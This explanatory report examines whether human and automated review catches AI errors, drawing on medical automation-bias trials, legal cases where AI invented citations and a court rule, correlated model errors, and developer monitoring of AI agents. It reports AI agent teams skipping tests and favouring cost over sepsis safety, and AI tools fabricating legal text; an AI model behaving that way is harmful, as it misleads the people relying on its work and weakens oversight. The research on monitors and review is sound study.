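The law firm's choice of model therefore matters for some parts of a letter and hardly at all for others. Almost any model is good enough to find the date a waiter started work if the employee compares it with the contract and software does the counting. But she could miss a persuasive wrong answer about whether several summers and a few winter weekends add up to continuous employment, so for that question the firm should pay for the better model as well as the ten minutes.

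## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Spending ten minutes reviewing a letter helps only if the employee disagrees with the draft when it is wrong. Much of the evidence on how often reviewers do this comes from medicine, where researchers can knowingly give doctors false advice and count how many follow it.

### Automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, credit Mosier and colleagues with naming it and dividing the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In a commission error, someone acts on bad advice from a machine. For example, the law firm's employee might work out from the statute that the notice period is sixty days, then change her mind because the draft says thirty. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine did not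 flag it. If the firm's software highlighted doubtful citations, she might read only those and overlook a wrong one it had not highlighted.

In the best-known medical experiment on commission errors, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) into the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. To make the product credible, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design.

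| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the table compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may come from good advice improving their accuracy. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases, and the experiment can't show how radiologists would treat one that was wrong in 1 per cent.

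People may also defer to bad advice whatever its source. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians wrong advice, labelling some of it as from an AI and some as from a human expert. The advice lowered accuracy about equally under both labels. An employee who accepts a model's mistakes might therefore also accept mistakes from a confident trainee.

Older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms provides some evidence about misleading prompts. Incorrect prompts led readers to miss cancers they had found without help. In one analysis that Roy and colleagues cite, the software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. This differs from the Dratsch experiment, in which skill protected readers.

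Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a real model instead of a simulated one. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cancerous cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with the model's estimates on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

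Of the 560 estimates that the experts made with the model's help, 67 crossed the 25 per cent line to agree with the model. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these and introduced one in the other 38. Yet the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell from about 14 points to about 12. This can happen because they gave the model's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. An expert who first said 20 per cent and then saw a prediction of 40 would tend to finish near 30. If the truth was 24, the expert's error would grow only from 4 points to 6, but the estimate would move to the wrong side of the line.

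The 38 harmful changes are about 7 per cent of the 560 assisted estimates, similar to the 6 to 11 per cent in earlier medical studies. But this does not measure how often reviewers missed the model's errors, because the 560 include all the cases in which the model was right. Also, nobody repeated the task without the model, so some of the changes in both directions may have occurred because people often answer differently when they do a difficult visual task twice.

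### Physicians who use language models

The advice in those experiments was a category or a number. A language model also gives reasons, which could make its mistakes easier to spot or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

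The physicians with sound recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with altered ones averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the second group lost about 28 points on each. Nobody had told the physicians to use ChatGPT, but about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but the trained physicians still scored lower when the recommendations were altered.

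The trial had no group without AI advice either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that measured performance against a baseline. It reports that correct AI support made accurate decisions much more likely, but incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

Reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so most of its advantage was lost when physicians used it.

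That result led Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, to change how physicians and the model worked together. They used the same cases with 70 American clinicians and instructed a GPT-4 model to compare its diagnoses with the clinician's, list where they disagreed, and criticise both. Some clinicians saw the model's opinion first. Others first wrote their own answers, pasted them into the system, and then decided whether to revise them.

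The clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85 per cent on average. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent before they saw the model's opinion and 82 per cent afterwards. The model alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from either group's final score. So the clinicians did better with the model, but the trial found no evidence that a clinician with the model did better than the model alone.

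Among the clinicians who answered before consulting the model, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted it and fell in 12. The averages do not show that patients in those 12 cases would have been better off if the doctor had not consulted the model. Everett and colleagues did not insert errors, so their trial shows how clinicians use generally good advice, while the trial in Pakistan shows what happens when much of the advice is bad. Both trials used models from before 2026, and newer models make fewer mistakes on such cases. Neither trial shows how well physicians catch a mistake that appears once in a hundred cases, which is closer to what the law firm needs to know.

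### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI and radiologists together in ordinary breast screening, and its results are much more encouraging. According to Lund University, two radiologists traditionally read every mammogram. In MASAI, an AI program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read this way or by two radiologists without AI.

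*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after one screening and before the next is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. It matters because a program that finds more cancers might only be finding more of those that would never have caused harm. The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

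| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the true ratio could plausibly be between 0.65 and 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out a 20 per cent increase, and they did rule it out. The trial does not prove that interval cancers became rarer. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant. The panel reports that radiologists' reading work also fell by 44 per cent.

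MASAI is compatible with the Dratsch experiment because the two studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues measured what radiologists do when the advice is wrong, whereas MASAI measured how many cancers radiologists and the program together missed among women who came for screening. Some of MASAI's radiologists may well have overlooked a cancer because the program gave it a low score. The interval cancer rate includes any such miss that later came to light, but it also reflects the cancers that radiologists would have overlooked without the program.

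A hospital could not have learned this by testing the program on old images and the radiologists without it. Radiologists may look at an image differently when a program has marked it, and the risk score also decides whether a second radiologist sees the image. The combined result could easily have been worse than either test suggested. Roy and colleagues cite a large study of the older marking software in which radiologists were less accurate with it (AUC 0.871) than without it (AUC 0.919).

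The same problem arises at the law firm. Its expected error rate of 1.1 per cent in released letters assumed that the employee would miss only 20 per cent of the wrong drafts. Suppose the firm measured that miss rate accurately, but only on letters written by trainees. If the employee reads the model's tidier drafts less suspiciously and misses half of the wrong ones, the true error rate is about 2.7 per cent.

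The firm could test this with a randomised trial like MASAI. It would randomly assign half of its questions to the model and the employee and half to a lawyer working alone, then have an outsider grade the letters without knowing which group each came from. With 500 letters in each group, error rates of 3 and 2 per cent would produce about 15 and 10 mistakes, a gap that often arises by chance. A year's letters would give about 180 and 120 mistakes, a convincing difference, but grading them would take 2,000 hours at ten minutes a letter. A small firm will probably have to settle for weaker evidence, though a company that sells the same system to hundreds of firms has less excuse for doing so.

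Changing one part of the arrangement can also make a trial out of date. MASAI used version 1.7 of its program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with the newer 2.1 and found that the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score rose from 87.1 to 93.5 per cent. Under MASAI's rule, this apparent improvement would change which images get a second reader, so a hospital that installs version 2.1 has a promising arrangement that differs slightly from the one in the trial.

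### Two reviews that failed

In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review a welfare compliance system. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* describes the system as automatically penalising jobseekers. Deloitte's report appeared in July 2025. Tadros and Karp's *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (2025) revealed that the report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte admitted that it had used AI.

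The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the report without noticing the errors. An academic who studies welfare noticed them, and a journalist then contacted the department. Its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, asked Deloitte for a response by the end of the day. A corrected version followed in October, and the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page records more corrections in February 2026. Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22 per cent of the contract.

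In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It did not say who skipped which step. If the letter is accurate, the firm had a review process that should have applied to this report, and its client could not see that nobody was following it.

Reviewers at the law firm Pinsent Masons did look at the document. *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026) reconstructs what happened in unusual detail. Judge Mullen had asked the firm what power he had to release an insolvency practitioner from liability. A junior solicitor put the question to an AI program that the firm was piloting, and it invented the text of a rule giving courts this power. The real rule with that number is about who may make an application. The program's answer included advice to check the wording on the government's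 legislation website, but the junior solicitor does not appear to have done so.

On 30 March 2026, a little after noon, the junior solicitor sent a draft letter containing the invented rule to a partner and a senior associate. The partner took the quotation at face value and replied at 1.10 pm that the letter looked "good to go". An hour later the senior associate approved it after a cursory look, because the partner had already seen it. She had once searched for such a power and found none, but she supposed her colleague had found something she had missed. Neither reviewer knew that AI had helped write the letter. At 2.27 pm the junior solicitor asked the program for the exact wording again, and received the same invented text and another warning to verify it.

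The judge was surprised to learn of a clear rule he had never noticed, so he looked it up. When he asked for an explanation, the firm sent a second letter, also prepared by the junior solicitor using AI, that called the invented text a "summary" of several provisions. The judge found that explanation impossible to accept. SCC Online's *Verify Before You File* reports that he attributed the letters to a serious lack of care and judgement by the junior solicitor rather than dishonesty. He also criticised the partner and the senior associate for failing to check the work, Jacqueline So (2026) reports in *Judge lambasts two-time artificial intelligence misuse by global firm Pinsent Masons*. The firm reported itself to the solicitors' regulator.

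Both reviewers were qualified, and they could have checked the real rule on a free public website in a minute or two. They seem to have judged the letter by whether it made sense, and the invented rule did, because it answered the judge's question perfectly. The law firm's employee has the same problem with "thirty days".

### Stated and operating controls

An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary, distinguishes between a stated control, an operating control and evidence that the operating control worked. A stated control, such as "AI outputs are subject to human review", sets out what should happen. An operating control makes it happen, for example by providing a reviewer who has the training, sources, time and authority to reject an output. Evidence that it worked could include records of what the reviewer examined and which outputs she rejected.

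Deloitte had a stated review process but, by its own account, did not follow it. Pinsent Masons' review took place only in the sense that two people approved the letter. But the firm had good evidence of what had happened, because its AI program had kept 59 pages of the junior solicitor's conversations. Without them, the judge would have had to rely much more on what the lawyers remembered and were willing to say.

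Laws can also require a control without ensuring that it works. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) explains that the Act classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and makes ongoing human oversight a condition of deployment. Gitau supports the requirement but warns that automation bias can defeat it, especially when a doctor is short of time and the system seems authoritative. A hospital could have a qualified radiologist review every AI suggestion, and the radiologist could still accept most of the wrong ones. Lawyers would have to judge whether such a review satisfies the Act.

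Gitau adds that oversight may weaken over time. Hospitals want AI partly because they have too few specialists. But specialists who leave routine images to a program get less practice reading them and may become worse at noticing its mistakes, so a reviewer who passed a test in the first year might fail it in the fifth.

The law firm could test its reviewer using the method from these experiments. Each month it could plant 50 drafts with known mistakes among the real ones and count how many she stops. If she stopped 30, her miss rate on planted mistakes would be 40 per cent, give or take about 14 points. The firm would have to remove the other 20 before they reached clients. The planted mistakes would also have to be as plausible as the model's own, because obvious ones, such as a notice period of 114 weeks, would be easy to catch.

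### What helps a reviewer

More time helps reviewers somewhat, but it doesn't always stop them from following a model's errors. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 under each condition. But they relied on the model significantly more under time pressure, and when they followed it into error, their estimates were off by about 28 points on average, compared with 19 without the countdown. The physicians in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes for each case and still followed bad advice. More time will help the firm's employee if she uses it to look up the statute, but probably not if she just rereads the draft.

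Access to sources is not enough either, since the physicians in Pakistan could use conventional medical resources and Pinsent Masons' lawyers could open the legislation website. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, which is still a good reason to put the relevant section of the statute next to each draft, though none of the trials described here tested that measure separately. The firm could also require the employee to copy the sentence that supports the notice period into the file before she can approve the letter, which would at least make her open the source.

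Warnings about particular answers have better experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. They assessed six cases alongside ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain could be as small as 1.4 points. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't separate their effects. The traffic light also depended on the other models detecting the errors, so some of the gain may have come from them rather than from physicians being more careful.

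Explanations seem less useful than warnings. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin et al., 2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not fix this. It also cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though they contained errors. A firm that asks its model to justify each notice period may therefore make wrong drafts more convincing. A quotation from the statute is different, because the employee can compare it with the original.

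Experience usually helps reviewers. It reduced reliance on the model in both the pathology study and the Dratsch experiment, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that radiological training was strongly protective in a small simulation. But confidence can mislead. Pathology experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the model a little less, while those who were more confident when using the model relied on it more. The employee's confidence in a reviewed letter may partly reflect how confidently the draft was worded.

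There is only weak evidence for having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer, a popular recommendation that should stop them from starting with the AI's idea. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the model's opinion first, and did about nine points worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. This may be because the model was usually right, so its influence helped. With a less accurate model, answering first might be better.

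Clinicians who answered first also influenced the model, because they pasted their answers into it. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model listed all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the model went first. The model had been told to ignore the clinician's answer. A firm that wants two separate opinions should therefore have the employee record hers where the model cannot read it. Doing this for every letter would use up most of the time the model saves, but a random sample would show the firm how often she changes a right answer to a wrong one.

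The trials do not directly test the effect of having authority to reject an output, because every physician in them was free to do so. The Mondaq article argues that reviewers who are technically allowed to reject outputs have much less authority in practice if they have to clear several hundred by the end of the day. That is plausible, and it suggests that reviewers may catch fewer errors in ordinary workplaces than in the trials. The physicians in Pakistan accepted advice they could have refused, even though they had no queue of clients and no manager asking why a letter was late.

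## Whether several checks fail together

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same mistakes. Suppose the law firm hires a second employee, and each of the two misses 20 per cent of the wrong drafts. If their misses are independent, meaning that the second is equally likely to miss a mistake whether or not the first missed it, only 4 per cent of the wrong drafts (20 per cent of 20 per cent) will get past both. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, similarly calculates that two inspectors who each find 70 per cent of faulty parts should together find 91 per cent, which also assumes independence.

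### The arithmetic of two checks

Let m be the miss rate of each check, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the checks are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same drafts. The chance that both miss a given mistake is:

both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

The first term is the chance that both employees miss a mistake if their checks are independent, and the second is the extra chance that correlation adds. With 50 wrong drafts and a miss rate of 20 per cent, two get past both employees if ρ is 0. If ρ is 0.6, the chance that both miss a mistake is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6 per cent, and about seven get past. One employee alone would miss ten, so the second is stopping three mistakes instead of the eight the firm expected.

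The second employee still misses only 20 per cent of all wrong drafts, but she misses 68 per cent of those her colleague missed.

A small correlation between the checks' failures matters more when the checks are good. If each check misses 1 per cent of mistakes, two independent checks would both miss one in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.1, they would both miss about one in 900.

Two people who never speak can still make correlated errors, because some mistakes are harder to see than others. Suppose 40 of the 50 wrong drafts contain an obvious mistake, which each employee misses 5 per cent of the time, and the other ten contain a subtle one, which each misses 80 per cent of the time. On average, each employee then misses ten drafts, or 20 per cent, and both miss the same six or seven, nearly all of them subtle. The correlation between their errors is about 0.56.

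### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable results by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. The classic test of this idea is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to think was correct.

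Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times, given their individual failure rates. This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one programmer remembered that the angle between the points could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher doesn't explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Alternatively, testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones.

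A second program still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a program picked at random failed about 700 times in the million cases, while a random pair failed together about 13 times, so the pair was about 50 times safer than one program. If the failures had been independent, a pair would have failed together only 0.4 times, so multiplying the failure rates made a pair look more than 30 times safer than it was. Knight and Leveson warn that they tested only one problem and that the result may not extend to others.

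### Models that make the same mistakes

A firm that wants one model to check another might choose models from different companies, hoping they will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on existing results from two public leaderboards. The first had 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the second had 71 models answering 14,042. Accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the paper compared each pair only on questions that both got wrong. On the first leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, which had fewer options per question, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

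These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong at once, so they are not values of ρ. They matter to a firm that has two models answer each question and sends any disagreement to a lawyer. When both models are wrong, the lawyer sees the question if their answers differ, but nobody reviews it if both give the same wrong answer, such as "thirty days".

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. Buying from a second company may therefore add less independence than a buyer expects.

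It is less clear why accuracy makes models more alike. Kim and colleagues point to research showing that different networks represent language in similar ways. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggests that developers train their models on much of the same internet text, adjust them with similar human feedback and use similar designs. Better models may also have stopped making the easy, varied mistakes, so the questions they still get wrong are those with a tempting wrong answer. For some questions, the official answer may itself be wrong, in which case two models that both answered correctly would count as sharing a mistake.

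Spiro measured correlation directly, using probability forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models' errors were equally large, averaging their forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for three independent forecasts.

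The comparison with people is rough, because the human figures come from other research. Some of the correlation would also appear between any two forecasters, because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome. Two strangers who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. These models are also old by the standards of late 2026, though Kim and colleagues' findings give no reason to expect better ones to be more varied.

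The Colombian law tests are newer and closer to the firm's field. Manrique and colleagues had 15 models vote on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The models averaged about 75 per cent, so a majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time if their errors had been independent.

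Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. This is slightly too strong, since the vote did better than 11 of the 15 models even though it gave the weakest models the same weight as the strongest. A firm that did not know which model was best would have gained from voting, but one that has tested its models can use the best one.

Correlated errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was larger when both models came from the same company. If the law firm uses an AI checker to estimate its error rate, the estimate will probably be too low.

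The café owner has a similar problem if she gets a second opinion from another firm that uses a similar model. In a simulation, Kim and colleagues had up to 20 employers rank the same applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have had no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent had none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but an applicant whom the models undervalue gains little by applying elsewhere.

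### Reviewers who know about each other

Human reviewers may also work less carefully because they know someone else is checking. The political scientist Scott Sagan described this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which warned that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he calls it "social shirking", when people slacken "in the belief that others will take up the slack". The senior associate's cursory approval of the invented rule at Pinsent Masons fits this description.

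Sagan also argues that a backup can encourage managers to take more risks. The space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber seals in the joint that failed in 1986. Managers at the company that made the booster rocket first wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds after an official reminded them of the second seal. The cold had stiffened both seals. Other accounts attribute the disaster more to pressure to launch or to NASA's rules for accepting risk. The law firm would make a similar mistake if it cut each review from ninety seconds to sixty because a second review had been added.

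The harm from shirking depends on how quickly effort falls as guards are added. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards together achieve nothing. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that these numbers are assumptions. If each extra guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, six guards together are about 91 per cent effective. Bunn adds that there was no public data on which assumption was right, and recommends using mock attacks to find out.

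Experiments suggest that inspectors do shirk when someone else also checks, but that this rarely cancels the benefit of a second check. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had apparently already inspected and marked. The robot marked the boards correctly for a long time, then missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, and those working alone found 4.2, so the miss rate was 34 per cent with the robot and 16 per cent without it. Both groups had looked at almost the whole surface of the boards, so a manager who monitored only how much of each letter an employee had opened would probably not notice such a lapse.

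In Cymek's later experiments, people searched simulated medical images in pairs, one person after the other. The second person spent significantly less time searching when they could see the first person's marks, but showed no sign of reduced effort when the marks were hidden. In both arrangements, pairs found more targets than people working alone. Hiding the first person's marks therefore seems to keep up the second person's effort, though pairs who worked this way also raised more false alarms than people working alone.

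### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also leave a problem for someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required it to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

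Teams of agents chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Good behaviour by a model working alone, or by a team on one task, was therefore a poor guide to how a team would behave on a different task.

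Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. Each programmer in a team was assigned one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix this if they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they statistically explain 84 per cent of it. The explanation worked less well for the news task. The researchers also used another model to identify the behaviours in the agents' records, and that model had access to each program's results, which may have influenced its judgement.

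Several popular remedies were unreliable. Having agents review each other's work did not consistently help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not bring teams up to the level of single agents. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety requirements document for everyone. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, and did the same on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points short.

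All the models came from one company, so other agents may respond differently. But the remedy is easy to copy. The law firm could make one agent or employee responsible for the whole answer, with permission to change any part of it. Otherwise, one agent could find the statute, another calculate the notice period and a third write the letter, all correctly, while nobody checks whether the waiter's contract is seasonal.

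### Making checks more independent

In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 shut down 39 seconds into its first flight because it could not handle a large number. The backup computer was identical, received the same number and shut down too. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) uses the case to explain why engineers build backups to different designs. Experiments suggest that different designs make a system safer than identical copies do, but less safe than it would be if the backups failed fully independently.

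Giving the backup different information makes a shared failure even less likely. Aircraft can measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite signals, and conditions that cause errors in one instrument may not affect the others. Downer notes that even these instruments are not perfectly independent, since a violent storm could damage all of them. At the law firm, one employee could check the draft while the other works from the waiter's contract and the current statute, without seeing the draft. The second would then have a better chance of noticing a mistake the first had missed.

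The Colombian tests illustrate why evidence may matter more than an extra opinion. Some of the hardest questions were about the text of a government resolution that the researchers had not supplied, and nearly every model got them wrong. Adding a sixteenth model to the vote would probably not have changed this, but giving the resolution to one of the 15 might have.

Exact tests are useful because they do not depend on whether a mistake looks plausible. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong drafts misquote the statute and 30 apply it wrongly. The employee misses eight of the misquotations, because they read well, and two of the wrong applications, which gives her usual miss rate of 20 per cent. A simple program that compares every quotation with the current statute would catch all 20 misquotations but none of the wrong applications. Its miss rate would be 60 per cent, but only two wrong drafts would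 get past both the program and the employee. If the firm instead added a second employee who also missed 20 per cent, and whose misses had a correlation of 0.6 with the first employee's, about seven would get past both. When choosing a second check, the firm should ask which of the existing check's misses it would catch.

### Measuring the correlation

The firm can estimate ρ with the planted mistakes it already uses to test its reviewer. Both checkers need to examine every planted draft without seeing the other's verdict, including drafts that the other has rejected. If b is the share that both miss, and each has the same miss rate m, the formula for two checks gives:

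ρ = (b − m²) / (m(1 − m))

Suppose the firm plants 100 mistakes over several months. Each employee misses 20, and they miss 14 of the same ones. The estimated correlation is (0.14 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.63. If they had missed only four of the same ones, it would be zero. The estimate is rough because it depends on how the second employee handled just the 20 drafts whose mistakes the first one missed, and the true correlation could easily be 0.4 or 0.8. Even so, it would show the firm that it should not multiply the two miss rates.

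This test measures whether the employees find the same mistakes hard to spot. To measure shirking as well, the firm could mark a random half of the planted drafts "approved by a colleague". If an employee misses 20 per cent of the mistakes in the unmarked drafts and 35 per cent of those in the marked ones, the label is making her less careful, and the firm should remove it.

Airport scanners routinely insert fake images of weapons into pictures of passengers' bags, partly because people who rarely see a target become more likely to miss one when it appears. This helps the screeners, but planting mistakes also makes it harder to measure how often people normally miss them. If the law firm doubles the number of wrong drafts by planting more, its employees may become more alert and miss a smaller share than they would without the test.

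The choice of planted mistakes also affects the result. If a manager creates them by changing figures at random, the two employees may miss different ones, and the correlation will look reassuringly low. The model's own real mistakes are better, because they include ones that are easy to believe. But the firm can collect only mistakes that somebody eventually found. The collection will lack any mistake that the model, both employees and the lawyer who prepared the test all believe to be correct, so the true correlation is probably higher than the firm's estimate.

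## What outsiders can learn about AI developers and their models

The law firm can plant mistakes among its own letters to test its reviewers, but it cannot do the same inside the company that built its model. It doesn't know how carefully the developer's staff check their work or what went wrong before the model's release. To find out, it has to rely on the developer's publications and legally required disclosures, reports from outside assessors who have seen internal data, and tests that anyone can run on the released model. The café owner has to hope that the firm has looked at this evidence.

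### What developers publish

A developer's own reports can be the most detailed evidence, since only its staff can see everything. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a 186-page risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its automated screening for chemical and biological misuse. This admission is easier to believe than praise because a company has little reason to invent it, but it also suggests there may be other gaps nobody has noticed.

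Published figures often leave out the number an outsider most needs. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor examined more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. These figures don't include how many decisions deserved blocking, so an outsider can't work out what share the monitor missed. Even if every block was justified, the monitor missed 16 per cent of the decisions that deserved blocking if there were 25,000 of them, and about 90 per cent if there were 200,000.

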